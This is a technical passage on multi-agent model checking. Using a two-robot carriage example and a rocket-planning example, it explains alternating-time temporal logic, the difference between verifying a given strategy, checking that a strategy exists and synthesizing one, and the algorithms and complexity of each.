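# Checking a given strategy and computing one in multi-agent model checking

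## Strategies, goals and three questions about them

Model checking determines by computation whether a system has a given property. The user models the system, normally as a finite graph of its possible states, and expresses the property as a formula in some logic. A program called the model checker then works out whether the formula is true in the model. The method was developed for hardware and software, where the property typically concerns behavior over time, such as that the machine never deadlocks or that every request eventually gets an answer.

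In a multi-agent system, several components, such as robots, software processes or people, each choose their own actions in a shared environment. The interesting properties of such systems are often about what the agents can achieve. Jamroga (2015), in *Logical Methods for Specification and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems*, asks whether a team of robots can get everyone out of a burning building, and whether a voter can prove to a blackmailer how she voted. In this field, an agent "can" bring something about when it has a strategy for doing so, which is a rule that specifies the agent's action in each situation.

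In strategy verification, the user gives a model checker a strategy and asks whether it achieves a goal. In strategy synthesis, the user gives only a goal and asks the program to produce a strategy for it. A third question, easily mistaken for either of these, is whether any strategy for the goal exists. Researchers use the word "verification" for more than one of these tasks, so they need exact definitions.

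### The model: two robots and a carriage

The usual model is the concurrent game structure, a finite graph of states in which all agents choose actions at once and the joint choice fixes the next state. Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (2002), made it the common ground for systems whose parts interact with an environment. In the notation that Jamroga uses, it is a tuple M = (Agt, St, Act, d, o, V):

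- Agt is the finite set of agents, St the set of states and Act the set of actions.
- d(a, q) is the set of actions open to agent a in state q. It is never empty.
- o is the transition function. It takes a state and a joint action (one available action for each agent) and returns exactly one next state.
- V attaches to each state the atomic propositions that are true there, such as "the door is open".

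The transition function is deterministic, so once every agent has chosen an action, only one next state is possible. An agent's only uncertainty about the future is therefore what the other agents will do.

*Synthesis and Verification of Uniform Strategies for Multi-Agent Systems* (Pilecki, Bednarczyk and Jamroga, 2014) illustrates its definitions with an example small enough to check by hand. Two robots push a carriage from opposite sides around a loop with three positions. The states are q0, q1 and q2, and the propositions pos0, pos1 and pos2 mark where the carriage is. In every state each robot can push or wait. They push equally hard, so the carriage moves only when exactly one of them pushes.

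| Carriage now at | Both push, or both wait | Only robot 1 pushes | Only robot 2 pushes |
|---|---|---|---|
| q0 | q0 | q1 | q2 |
| q1 | q1 | q2 | q0 |
| q2 | q2 | q0 | q1 |

Three states with four joint actions each make twelve transitions. Each additional agent multiplies the number of joint actions, so ten robots with the same two actions would have 1,024 joint actions in each state.

### Strategies and their outcome sets

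The coalition is the group of agents whose strategy is being examined. It can contain any number of agents, from none to all. The theory assumes nothing about the agents outside the coalition, who may obstruct it, help it or act at random.

A memoryless strategy for agent a depends only on the current state. Formally, it is a function σ from St to Act that picks an action from d(a, q) in each state q. Robot 1 has two options in each of three states, so it has eight memoryless strategies. A perfect-recall strategy may depend on the whole history, the finite sequence of states visited so far, and there are infinitely many such strategies. In one of Jamroga's examples, robot 1 pushes whenever the history has even length and ends in q0, and otherwise waits. A strategy for a coalition consists of one strategy for each member.

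A path is an infinite sequence of states in which each state follows from the one before it by some joint action. The outcome set out(q, σ) contains every path from q that can occur when the coalition follows σ and the others act freely. A path belongs to the set if it starts in q and each step results from an available joint action in which every coalition member plays what σ prescribes. Suppose robot 1 always waits. At each step, the carriage then either stays put or moves to the next state in the direction robot 2 pushes it, which is from q0 to q2, from q2 to q1, or from q1 to q0. The outcome set contains the path that stays in q0 forever, the path that circles forever, and every path that mixes stopping and moving in that direction.

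So far every agent sees the whole state. To drop that assumption, we add a relation for each agent that records which states look the same to it. In Jamroga and Penczek's version of the carriage, in *Specification and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems*, robot 1 sees only the colour of the floor and robot 2 only its texture. Positions 0 and 2 look alike to robot 1, and positions 0 and 1 look alike to robot 2. A uniform strategy picks the same action in all situations the agent cannot tell apart. For memoryless strategies, these are states that look alike, and for perfect-recall strategies, they are histories of equal length that look alike step by step. Only four of robot 1's eight memoryless strategies are uniform.

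The uniformity condition is needed because an agent cannot carry out a strategy that depends on facts it cannot observe. Jamroga retells a standard example in which a guard sets a vault's one-digit code to 0 or 1 each morning, and a robber who cannot see the code wants to open the vault. "Enter 0 if the code is 0, and 1 if it is 1" is a function from states to actions, so without the uniformity condition the robber would count as able to open the vault. The condition rules out such strategies. It leaves fewer candidates, but it makes good strategies harder to find because one can no longer choose the action in each state separately.

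### What a coalition can enforce

Older temporal logics can express that something happens on every path, or on at least one. Alur and colleagues found neither quite right for systems with several independent parts. Their example is a protocol that coordinates processors' access to memory. Engineers wanted to rule out states in which a processor is permanently blocked from a memory cell, so the processor had to have access whatever the others did. But the formula they checked guaranteed only that the processor could read and write if all the others cooperated.

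Alternating-time temporal logic, or ATL, has an operator for exactly this. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ means that coalition A has a strategy that enforces the goal φ. ATL builds its formulas ψ by the grammar

ψ ::= p | ¬ψ | ψ ∧ ψ | ⟨⟨A⟩⟩Xψ | ⟨⟨A⟩⟩Gψ | ⟨⟨A⟩⟩(ψ U ψ)

where p is an atomic proposition. The part after the double brackets is the goal, a condition on paths. Xψ holds on a path if ψ is true in the next state, and Gψ if ψ is true now and always afterwards. The goal ψ₁ U ψ₂ ("until") requires ψ₂ to become true at some point and ψ₁ to be true at every step before that. Fψ, "now or at some later time", abbreviates true U ψ.

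In ATL, each pair of brackets governs a single temporal operator. The larger logic ATL* allows any combination of them. For example, the ATL* formula ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩(F pos0 ∧ F pos1 ∧ F pos2) means that the two robots have one joint strategy that eventually takes the carriage to every position. The formula is true because the carriage reaches every position if robot 1 always pushes and robot 2 always waits.

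The clause that gives the brackets their meaning is short:

M, q ⊨ ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ if and only if there is a strategy σ for A such that φ holds on every path in out(q, σ).

The left-hand side means "the formula is true in state q of model M". The right-hand side has two quantifiers, "there is a strategy" followed by "every path". If A is empty, no agent needs a strategy, and the formula means that φ holds on all paths from q. If A contains every agent and they all see the whole state, each strategy produces one path, and the formula means that φ holds on some path.

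"There is a strategy" always refers to a class of strategies. In the original definition, the class is perfect-recall strategies. Jamroga proves that for plain ATL with full information, the same formulas are true with memoryless strategies. The class does matter for ATL* and for agents who see only part of the state. With partial information, definitions also differ on where the strategy has to succeed. Pilecki and colleagues count only the paths that start in the actual state, while some other definitions also require success from every state the coalition cannot distinguish from it.

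Pilecki and colleagues list three formulas that hold in q0 when both robots see everything, and each is easy to confirm from the transition table.

The formula ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩F pos1 means that the robots together can bring the carriage to position 1. If robot 1 pushes and robot 2 waits, the carriage gets there in one step.

The formula ¬⟨⟨1⟩⟩F pos1 means that robot 1 alone cannot guarantee that pos1 eventually holds. Whatever strategy it follows, the outcome set contains a path on which robot 2 acts the same way as robot 1 at every step and the carriage never leaves q0.

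⟨⟨1⟩⟩G ¬pos1 means that robot 1 can by itself keep the carriage away from position 1 forever. The strategy is to wait in q0 and push in q2. From q0 the carriage then stays or goes to q2, and from q2 it stays or returns to q0. The carriage never reaches q1, so robot 1 can choose either action there, and two of the eight memoryless strategies therefore work.

Robot 1 loses this last ability if it sees only the colour of the floor. The winning strategy needs different actions in q0 and q2, which look the same to robot 1. If it waits in both, robot 2 can push the carriage from q0 to q2 and on to q1. If it pushes in both, robot 2 only has to wait once for the carriage to reach q1. Memory does not help, because robot 1 must wait on the first move and afterwards cannot tell whether the carriage has moved to q2, where the robot must push, or is still in q0, where pushing could move the carriage to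 q1.

The negated formula, "robot 1 has no strategy", means that every strategy of robot 1 fails on some path, possibly a different path for each strategy. It does not imply that robot 2 has a counterstrategy, a single strategy that prevents the goal whatever robot 1 does. For F pos1, robot 2 does have one, which is to push in q0 and wait in q2. But starting from q0, robot 1 cannot enforce the goal that the carriage is at position 0 after the next step, and robot 2 cannot prevent it. Robot 1 would have to match robot 2's action, and robot 2 would have to avoid a match, but they choose their actions simultaneously.

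### Three tasks and one quantifier

With these definitions the three tasks can stand side by side. Let q be the initial state of M.

| Task | Input | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy verification | M, σ, φ | Does φ hold on every path in out(q, σ)? | Yes, or no (often with a path on which φ fails) |
| Existence check | M, A, φ | Is there a σ for A such that φ holds on every path in out(q, σ)? | Yes or no |
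| Strategy synthesis | M, A, φ | The same | Such a σ, or a report that the class searched contains none |

The three questions differ in how they treat "is there a σ", the existential quantifier over strategies. Verification has no such quantifier because the user supplies σ. The existence check determines whether a suitable σ exists and returns only true or false. Synthesis must also return such a σ, called a witness strategy, if there is one.

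In one example, robot 1 has full information and the goal G ¬pos1 from q0. If a user submits the strategy "always wait", the answer is no, and any path that starts q0, q2, q1 is a counterexample. This does not show whether any of the other seven memoryless strategies works. If the user submits "wait in q0, push elsewhere", the answer is yes, which also shows that a successful strategy exists. An existence check returns yes without needing a strategy from the user, and synthesis returns one of the two memoryless strategies that work. Negative answers differ mainly in how many strategies they rule out. A no from verification rules out only the submitted strategy, while a no from the existence check rules out the whole class, which is infinite with perfect recall.

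The distinction between existence and synthesis is less familiar but quite old. In a 1969 paper on the philosophical problems of artificial intelligence, which Jamroga discusses, McCarthy and Hayes distinguished three senses in which a computer program might be "able" to achieve something. In the weakest, a suitable subroutine exists, whether or not the program has any information about it. In the next, the program could prove from what is in its memory that the subroutine would work. In the strongest, its ordinary problem-solving procedure will find the subroutine. Jamroga connects the strongest sense with strategy synthesis, while an existence check with full information establishes the weakest. All three senses concern what a program can do, which is separate from what it will do.

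Ordinary ATL model checking is the existence check. Its input is a model and a formula but no strategy, and the double brackets in the formula supply the quantifier. It is still commonly called "verification". *ATL*AS* (Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli, 2025) presents a tool for "the verification of strategic abilities" and defines the problem as determining whether a formula is true in a game structure, with the same "there is a strategy, for all paths" clause. The term is defensible because the tool verifies the claim that an ability exists, but it can lead readers to think that someone had a strategy and tested it.

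The meaning of "synthesis" overlaps with that of "model checking". Alur and colleagues write that ATL model checking requires computing winning strategies, and they treat constructing a controller that keeps a machine within safe states as model checking a single ATL formula. Pilecki and colleagues distinguish the two tasks more carefully, presenting their tool's ability to return a strategy as a separate feature from verifying that one exists. Aruta, Malvone and colleagues (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics*, separate checking a fixed candidate from discovering a promising one, and they identify discovery as the main computational burden for the short rule-based strategies they study. The safest way to tell what a published result covers is to check whether its input includes a strategy. If it does, the result is about that strategy; otherwise,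 it is about what the coalition could do.

### Complexity classes

Theorists compare the cost of such tasks by sorting them into complexity classes, according to how much time or memory the hardest inputs of a given size require. Six classes come up repeatedly in work on strategies:

- P: a deterministic machine solves the problem in a number of steps polynomial in the size of the input.
- NP: polynomial time is enough for a machine that may guess a solution and then check it.
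- Δ₂ᴾ: polynomial time is enough for a machine that may put a series of questions to an NP solver, each depending on the earlier answers.
- PSPACE: a polynomial amount of memory is enough, however long the computation takes.
- NEXP (also NEXPTIME): like NP, except that the guess and the check may take exponential time.
- 2EXPTIME: the number of steps is at most 2 to the power of 2 to the power of a polynomial.

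Each class contains the ones listed before it. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. A problem is in NP if it can be solved by guessing a short answer and checking it quickly, so deciding whether a strategy exists is in NP wherever strategies are short and quick to verify.

These ratings describe worst cases, and they depend on how the input is measured. Many results about ATL measure it by the number of transitions in the model, which can grow exponentially with the number of agents, as in the example of the ten robots. The number of states can grow in the same way. Engineers rarely list the states; they write a succinct description using variables and rules, and Alur and colleagues point out that the number of states is typically exponential in the length of this description. An algorithm that is polynomial in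 the size of the graph may therefore be exponential in the size of the description.

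## Checking a strategy that is already given

Once a user supplies a strategy, the coalition's choices are fixed and only the other agents' actions remain open. A program can delete every transition that the strategy rules out and check whether the goal holds on all remaining paths. Model checkers could check properties of all paths long before anyone used them on strategies, so verifying a strategy needs few new techniques.

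### Trimming the model

Take a model M, a coalition and a memoryless strategy σ for it. The check has three steps:

1. For each coalition member and each state, reduce the available actions to the one that σ prescribes there. The other agents keep all of theirs.
2. Delete every transition that requires an action no longer available. The result is the trimmed model, written M†σ.
3. Run an ordinary model checker on M†σ to find out whether φ holds on all paths from the initial state.

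Ågotnes, Goranko and Jamroga, in *Alternating-time Temporal Logics with Irrevocable Strategies*, define the trimmed model in just this way, as the old model with d(a, q) = {σₐ(q)} for every coalition member a. A path from q survives the deletions exactly when it belongs to the outcome set out(q, σ), which gives

φ holds on every path in out(q, σ) if and only if M†σ, q ⊨ Aφ.

The letter A here means "on all paths" and is unrelated to the coalition A in the ATL formulas. This notation comes from the older computation tree logic (CTL), which has only A or E ("on some path") where ATL has a coalition in double brackets.

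A CTL model checker works backwards through sets of states. To evaluate AG p, "p is true forever on all paths", it finds the states where AG p fails. It starts with the set of states where p is false, then repeatedly adds every state that has a transition into the set until there are none left to add. AG p is true in all other states.

### Two strategies for the carriage

Robot 1's goal is again G ¬pos1, and the carriage starts in q0. Fixing robot 1's action leaves two of the four transitions from each state, one for each action of robot 2.

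The strategy "wait in q0, push in q2" does not specify an action in q1, so we assume robot 1 pushes there too. The trimmed models for this strategy and for "always wait" are as follows.

| Carriage now at | Next state under "wait in q0, push elsewhere" | Next state under "always wait" |
|---|---|---|
| q0 | q0 or q2 | q0 or q2 |
| q1 | q1 or q2 | q1 or q0 |
| q2 | q2 or q0 | q2 or q1 |

For the first strategy, the checker begins with {q1}, since q1 is the only state where ¬pos1 is false. It looks for transitions into q1 and finds only the one from q1 to itself, so it adds no states to the set. AG ¬pos1 is therefore true in q0 and q2, and the strategy passes.

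For "always wait", the checker again begins with {q1}. This time it adds q2, which has a transition into the set, and then q0, which has a transition to q2. The set now contains the initial state, so the answer is no. Reading the additions in reverse order gives the counterexample path q0, q2, q1, on which robot 2 pushes twice while robot 1 waits.

The strategy has to cover every state the carriage can reach. Pilecki and colleagues at one point print the winning strategy as waiting in q0 and pushing in q1, where q1 is evidently a slip for q2. As printed, the rule leaves both actions open in q2, so the transition from q2 to q1 and the counterexample q0, q2, q1 both remain in the model.

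### Counterexamples that never end

The path q0, q2, q1 is a complete refutation after two steps, since nothing later can undo the visit to position 1. Other goals need an infinite counterexample. Suppose robot 1 follows the strategy that has just passed, but the goal is now GF pos0, meaning that the carriage is at position 0 infinitely often. Robot 2 can push in q0, which moves the carriage to q2, and then keep pushing, so that the robots push against each other in q2 forever. No finite part of this path refutes the goal, because the carriage could always return later.

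The checker reports such a path as a lasso, a finite stretch followed by a cycle that repeats forever. Here the stretch is q0 and the cycle is q2 alone. For goals about single paths, a failing strategy with finite memory always has a counterexample of this shape, because the model is finite.

Users prefer short lassos because they are easier to understand. *Small witnesses, accepting lassos and winning strategies in ω-automata and games* (Ehlers, 2011) surveys how hard it is to find the shortest one. A program can do this in polynomial time when an error is a path that visits one marked set of states infinitely often, but the problem is NP-complete when the path must visit each of several sets infinitely often. A checker may therefore find quickly that a strategy fails but return a longer lasso than necessary.

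### Goals that contain abilities

An ATL goal may itself contain a claim about what an agent can do, and then it matters when the checker deletes the transitions. Ågotnes and colleagues give an example with one agent and a resource. At the start, the agent can stay where it is or take the resource. If it takes the resource, it has control for one step and then never again. The strategy is to stay at the start forever, and the goal is that the agent can always gain control in the next step.

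Under the usual semantics of ATL, this strategy succeeds because the agent could take the resource at each moment, even though it never does. If the checker trims the model before evaluating the inner claim, the strategy fails because the transition to the resource is gone. To follow the usual semantics, the checker has to evaluate the inner claim in the original model, mark the states where it is true with a new proposition, and then trim the model.

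Ågotnes and colleagues do not call either reading wrong. Under the usual reading, a strategy is an intention that the agent may drop. Under the alternative, it is a commitment, which they consider the natural assumption in game theory and controller design. Someone installing a controller that will never deviate from its program probably wants the second reading. The two readings agree for goals without inner claims, such as all the carriage's goals in this section.

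### Strategies with memory

Deleting transitions works for memoryless strategies because they prescribe one action per state. A strategy with memory may prescribe different actions on different visits to the same state. In the previous section, for example, robot 1 pushes whenever the history has even length and ends in q0, and waits otherwise. It sometimes pushes and sometimes waits in q0, so neither action's transitions can be deleted there.

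In principle, the solution is to unfold the model into a tree in which every history is a separate node. As Ågotnes and colleagues point out, a strategy with memory is a memoryless strategy in this tree. But the tree is infinite. To keep the model finite, the strategy must use only finite memory. This one does, because it only needs to track whether the length of the history so far is odd or even.

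A finite automaton can represent such a strategy. *Cooperative Concurrent Games* (2023) calls this standard practice in work on concurrent games. The automaton has

- a finite set S of memory states, with an initial one s₀;
- an output function f, which gives the action f(s, q) for memory s in state q;
- an update function g, which gives the next memory g(s, q).

The checker then builds the product of the model and the automaton. Its states are pairs (q, s). There is a transition from (q, s) to (q′, g(s, q)) whenever the model can move from q to q′ with the coalition playing f(s, q). Each pair has the same atomic propositions as its model state q. The product is a trimmed model with one copy of each state for each memory state, and the checker treats it like any other trimmed model.

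For the odd-even strategy, the product has six states. The history containing q0 alone has length one, so the initial state is (q0, odd).

| Product state | Robot 1 | If robot 2 waits | If robot 2 pushes |
|---|---|---|---|
| q0, odd | waits | q0, even | q2, even |
| q0, even | pushes | q1, odd | q0, odd |
| q1, odd | waits | q1, even | q0, even |
| q1, even | waits | q1, odd | q0, odd |
| q2, odd | waits | q2, even | q1, even |
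| q2, even | waits | q2, odd | q1, odd |

The strategy fails the goal G ¬pos1 because robot 2 can wait twice. The carriage stays in q0 for the first step, and robot 1 pushes it into position 1 in the second. The counterexample in the product is (q0, odd), (q0, even), (q1, odd). Removing the memory states gives the path q0, q0, q1 in the original model.

Ehlers also treats "stand-alone" strategies, which take only the other player's actions as input, not the state, and use memory to keep track of everything else. The product works for them too, except that the memory changes with the other player's actions.

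Checking a strategy this way requires an explicit finite rule that names an available action for every combination of state and memory that can occur. Most perfect-recall strategies have no finite description, and a learned policy may not come as a rule that a checker can read. The checker also needs the model's transition function. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Alternating-Time Logic*, by Hahn, Perez and colleagues, deals with systems whose transitions are unknown. There is no known model to trim, so the paper uses a learning algorithm that samples the system's behavior.

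### What the check costs

Trimming the model takes one pass through its transitions. The computation needed for the rest of the check depends on the form of the goal. *Model Checking Logics of Strategic Ability*, by Bulling, Dix and Jamroga, collects the complexity results for the logics involved and measures the size of a model by its number of transitions.

| Form of the goal | Example | Model checking is complete for |
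|---|---|---|
| One temporal operator per path quantifier (CTL) | G ¬pos1 | P |
| "And", "or" and "not" between such operators (CTL⁺) | F pos0 ∧ F pos1 ∧ F pos2 | Δ₂ᴾ |
| Any combination of temporal operators on a path (LTL) | F(pos1 ∧ G ¬pos2) | PSPACE |

For CTL the running time is O(|M|·|φ|), which is linear in both the model and the formula. For linear temporal logic (LTL) it is 2^O(|φ|)·O(|M|). The exponential factor arises because the checker translates the negated goal ¬φ into an automaton that accepts exactly the paths on which φ fails, and this automaton can be exponentially larger than the formula. The checker then combines the automaton with the trimmed model and searches for a lasso that the automaton accepts, which would be a counterexample. The PSPACE complexity is less of a problem in practice than it may seem, since goals are usually short and the time is still linear in the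 model.

Ehlers considers games in which two players move in turn and the winning condition is part of the game graph, usually as a condition on the states that a play visits infinitely often. There is then no formula, so the slow translation is not needed. For all eight standard types of condition that Ehlers treats, checking a given strategy takes polynomial time in the combined size of the game and the strategy automaton. Ehlers uses this to show that deciding whether a winning strategy of at most a given size exists is in NP.

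The strategy is part of the input to this polynomial-time check, so its size matters. One of the eight types, the Streett condition, is a list of requirements of the form "if this happens infinitely often, then so does that". For instance, it can require that every process that keeps asking for a printer keeps getting one. A winning strategy for such a game may need memory exponential in the size of the game, which would make the input to the check exponentially large too.

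The amount of computation also depends on the number of agents. A model with n states, k agents and up to d actions per agent can have on the order of n·dᵏ transitions. For ten robots with two actions each, fixing the strategy of one robot only halves the number of joint actions in a state, from 1,024 to 512, while fixing the strategies of nine reduces it to two. Partial information adds very little computation. The checker compares the actions that the strategy prescribes in states that look alike to an agent and rejects the strategy if they differ. After that, it no longer needs to consider what the agents can see. If the definition also requires success from every state that looks like the initial one, a CTL checker can verify this from the same run, because it computes the whole set of states where Aφ is true.

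Checking a given strategy can take a long time even when the running time is linear. Pilecki and colleagues timed their program, which checks one candidate strategy after another, on a game in which workers attack and defend castles. In the largest instance, with seven workers, the program found a working strategy after no more than ten attempts, but it needed about 256 seconds, of which the CTL checks took about 229. The program stores every state separately, and other representations of the model might well be faster.

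### What a yes and a no establish

A yes from the checker holds for every behavior of the other agents that the model allows. They may remember the whole history, coordinate with each other, act at random, or know the coalition's strategy in advance. They may even see the coalition's action before choosing their own, which is how Hahn and colleagues define the ATL brackets. All of these behaviors produce paths in the trimmed model, and the checker has covered every such path.

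A negative result rules out far less. The path q0, q2, q1 refutes only the two of robot 1's eight memoryless strategies that wait in both q0 and q2. The path can still help repair the strategy, because it shows that the bad step happens in q2, where robot 1 waits. Changing that one action produces the strategy that passes.

A "no" answer also doesn't measure how often the strategy fails. Suppose robot 1 always pushes and the goal is F pos1, which means that the carriage eventually reaches position 1. The answer is no, because robot 2 might also push at every step. But if robot 2 tossed a fair coin at each step to decide whether to push, the chance that the carriage was still in q0 after ten steps would be 1 in 1,024, and in the long run the strategy would succeed with probability 1. The strategy "always wait" with the goal G ¬pos1 also gets a no, but against the same coin-tossing robot it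 would fail with probability 1. Distinguishing the two cases requires a different kind of analysis, using a model with probabilities.

### Fixing every agent

Fixing the other agents' strategies too, even with a good idea of what they will do, changes the question. When every agent has a strategy, the outcome is a single path, as *The Complexity of Concurrent Rational Synthesis* (2017) notes in its definitions, and the check amounts to a simulation. If the strategies are memoryless, the path revisits a state after at most as many steps as there are states and repeats from there, so the program only needs to follow it that far.

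The answer holds only for that combination of strategies. If robot 1 always waits and robot 2 always waits, the carriage stays in q0 and the goal G ¬pos1 is met. If robot 2 always pushes instead, the carriage is in position 1 after two steps. Of robot 2's eight memoryless strategies, only the two that push in both q0 and q2 defeat "always wait". Someone who tested robot 1 against the other six would see it succeed every time. Fixing only robot 1's strategy reveals the failure without anyone having to pick the right strategy for robot 2.

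Fixing every agent's strategy is still the right method when the question is about a particular combination of strategies, such as whether any agent would gain by departing from it. Ågotnes and colleagues describe counterfactual ATL, a logic in which the user can choose how many agents to fix. The formula Cᵢ(σ, φ) means that φ would be true if agent i committed itself to σ, and the checker evaluates it by trimming the model with σ. C₁(σ, AG ¬pos1) thus expresses the question about robot 1 alone. Nesting a second operator, as in C₁(σ, C₂(τ, AG ¬pos1)), trims the model again with robot 2's strategy τ and leaves the single path.

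## Computing a strategy when agents see the whole state

A program could find a strategy by checking every memoryless one in turn. Robot 1 has only eight, but an agent with two actions in each of 100 states has 2¹⁰⁰, which is more than 10³⁰. For plain ATL goals such as "reach p" and "always p", no such search is necessary if the agents see the whole state. The program works backwards from the goal and chooses the action for each state separately. (Under partial information it could not, because of the uniformity condition.)

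### Forcing the next state

The computation repeats a single operation. For a coalition A and a set of states Z, Pre(A, Z) is the set of states from which A can force the next state to be in Z. If B stands for all the other agents, then

Pre(A, Z) = {q : A has a joint action α in q such that o(q, α, β) ∈ Z for every joint action β of B}.

The same α has to work against every β. Control theorists call these states the controllable predecessors of Z.

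For robot 1 alone, we can read Pre off a table of the places where the carriage may end up.

| Carriage now at | Possible next states if robot 1 waits | Possible next states if robot 1 pushes |
|---|---|---|
| q0 | q0, q2 | q0, q1 |
| q1 | q0, q1 | q1, q2 |
| q2 | q1, q2 | q0, q2 |

Robot 1 can force the next state into {q0, q2} from q0 by waiting and from q2 by pushing. It cannot do so from q1, where either action may leave the carriage in place. So Pre({1}, {q0, q2}) = {q0, q2}. Pre({1}, {q1}) is empty, because every entry in the table contains two states. The two robots together can force the carriage into q1 from any state.

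If A contains every agent, Pre(A, Z) consists of the states with at least one transition into Z. If A is empty, it consists of the states whose transitions all lead into Z. A CTL checker already uses these two cases. Alur and colleagues obtain their ATL algorithm by replacing them with the general operator and keeping the CTL algorithm's loops unchanged.

### Two loops

Let P be the set of states where p is true. A coalition can reach p from a state if p is already true there, or if it can force the next state to be one from which it can reach p. It can keep p true forever if p is true now and it can force the next state to be one from which it can keep p true. The set W of states from which the coalition succeeds therefore satisfies

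- W = P ∪ Pre(A, W) for "reach p";
- W = P ∩ Pre(A, W) for "always p".

Such an equation may have several solutions, called fixpoints. For robot 1 and the goal F pos1, the first equation has four: {q1}, {q0, q1}, {q1, q2} and the set of all states. Only {q1} is correct, because robot 1 cannot guarantee that the carriage ever reaches position 1 from any other state. In general, the correct solution is the smallest one for "reach p" and the largest one for "always p". The loop for "reach p" therefore starts with P and adds states, while the loop for "always p" starts with P and removes them.

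```
reach(A, P):
    W := P
    round[q] := 0 for every q in P
    i := 0
    repeat
        i := i + 1
        New := Pre(A, W) minus W
        for every q in New:
            round[q] := i
            σ[q] := a joint action of A that forces the next state into W
        W := W ∪ New
    until New is empty
    return W and σ

always(A, P):
    W := P
    repeat
        Old := W
        W := P ∩ Pre(A, Old)
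    until W = Old
    for every q in W:
        σ[q] := a joint action of A that forces the next state into W
    return W and σ
```

Both loops stop because the model is finite. For an "until" goal ψ₁ U ψ₂, the algorithm runs the loop for "reach ψ₂" but adds a state to W only if ψ₁ is true there.

For robot 1 and the goal G ¬pos1, the loop starts with {q0, q2}, the states where the carriage is not at position 1. Pre({1}, {q0, q2}) is the same set, so the loop stops after one pass with W = {q0, q2}. To keep the carriage inside W, robot 1 must wait in q0 and push in q2. This procedure computes the same strategy that was proposed and passed the check in the previous section.

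The strategy works because each step ends in W and p is true everywhere in W. Any other choice of actions that stay in W would also work, so the final set describes all the winning strategies. In the example, these are the two memoryless strategies already found by hand. *Synthesis from LTL Specifications with Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2012) contrasts this with a forward search from the initial state, which only has to deal with states that can come up but returns a single strategy.

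### A plan for a rocket

For "reach p", staying in W is not enough. Jamroga's *Strategic Planning through Model Checking of ATL Formulae* (2004) modifies the ATL algorithm so that Pre returns pairs of a state and an action, which the program collects into a plan. The paper's twelve-state example shows why the program must record an action at the right moment.

Three agents, x, y and z, travel with a rocket that flies between London and Paris. The goal is to get a cargo to Paris. Agent x can load the cargo, unload it or fly the rocket. Agent y can unload or fly, and z can load or refuel. Any agent can also do nothing. A flight uses up the fuel and takes priority over loading and unloading. If nobody flies, the cargo goes in if more agents load than unload, comes out if more unload than load, and otherwise stays where it is.

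Agent x alone can guarantee success only if the cargo is already in Paris, since z can cancel x's vote to unload. Agents x and y together can also succeed from four other states, but not when the rocket is in London without fuel, because only z can refuel it. Agents x and z together can succeed from every state. The table gives the actions in Jamroga's plan for x and z. It also gives the round in which each state joins W, which follows from the rules of the example.

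| Rocket | Cargo | Fuel | Action of x | Action of z | Round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | in rocket | no | unload | nothing | 1 |
| London | in rocket | yes | fly | nothing | 2 |
| London | in rocket | no | load | refuel | 3 |
| London | London | no | load | load | 4 |
| Paris | in rocket | yes | unload | nothing | 4 |
| Paris | London | yes | fly | nothing | 5 |
| Paris | London | no | nothing | refuel | 6 |
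| London | London | yes | load | load | 7 |

The last row may look odd because, with the rocket and the cargo both in London, the guarantee takes longer with a full tank than with an empty one. With a full tank, y can fly the rocket to Paris before the cargo is on board, and the others then have to refuel it and bring it back.

Since x and z can succeed from all twelve states, W is the whole model, and every action, including doing nothing, stays in W. If x, y and z always do nothing, the cargo never leaves London, even though the coalition is always in a "winning" state. The recorded actions avoid such loops because an action recorded in round i forces the next state to be one added in an earlier round. The round number therefore falls at every step, whatever y does, and it cannot fall below zero. *Games on Graphs* (2024) proves the correctness of reachability strategies with the same kind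 of descending sequence, and *Linear Time Algorithm for Weak Parity Games* (2008) calls the round number the rank of a state.

Jamroga's algorithm adds a state-action pair to the plan only if the plan has no action for that state yet, so later passes never overwrite an earlier action. Otherwise, the final pass could replace "unload" with "nothing", since by then both actions lead into W.

The round in which a state is added also limits how many steps the coalition needs to reach the target from there. Every round except the last adds at least one state, so a coalition that can be sure of reaching the target can do so in at most as many steps as there are states, as de Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman note in *Concurrent Reachability Games* (2007).

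Each plan achieves only one goal. In Jamroga's example, a single agent can keep a system in its start state forever and can also bring it to a halt. The ATL formulas for these two abilities are both true, and so is their conjunction, but no single strategy does both. The algorithm therefore returns a plan only when the formula's outermost operator is a coalition in double brackets.

### Finding costs about as much as checking

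A program that recomputed Pre from scratch in every round could go through all m transitions up to n times, where n is the number of states. To avoid this, the program can store, for each state and each joint action of the coalition there, the number of transitions that lead outside W. When a state joins W, the program goes through the transitions into that state and lowers the matching counts. If a count reaches zero, the coalition has an action that forces the next state into W, so the state with that count joins W too. For robot 1 there are six counts, each equal to two before any state joins W.

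The program handles each transition once per temporal operator and evaluates the subformulas from the inside out. It therefore takes time O(m·ℓ) for a formula of length ℓ, which is the bound that Alur and colleagues prove for all of ATL. Their proof converts the model into a turn-based game, in which only one side has a choice in each state. The coalition first picks its joint action, and the other agents then respond. This game has O(m) states and transitions, and solving it in linear time is a standard result. *Introduction* (Fijalkow, 2026), the opening chapter of a textbook on games on graphs, describes the linear-time algorithm for reachability games as the most fundamental result in the book.

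The CTL check of a given strategy also takes time linear in the model and in the formula, and both problems are complete for P. So a user gains little by supplying a strategy for these goals, though this changes for ATL* and other goals about infinite behavior. One theoretical difference remains if we keep the formula fixed and let only the model grow. Alur and colleagues point out that CTL model checking then needs only a nondeterministic machine with logarithmic memory, whereas ATL model checking is still complete for P. This is because checking all paths reduces to finding a route through a graph, while finding a strategy reduces to a graph problem in which two sides take turns choosing the next edge.

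### When the number of agents is not fixed

The bound is linear in the number of transitions, which can grow exponentially with the number of agents. In *On the Expressiveness and Complexity of ATL*, Laroussinie, Markey and Oreiby analyze how this growth affects the complexity when the model does not list every joint action. In an implicit concurrent game structure, each state has an ordered list of conditions on the agents' actions, each paired with a next state. The system moves to the state paired with the first true condition.

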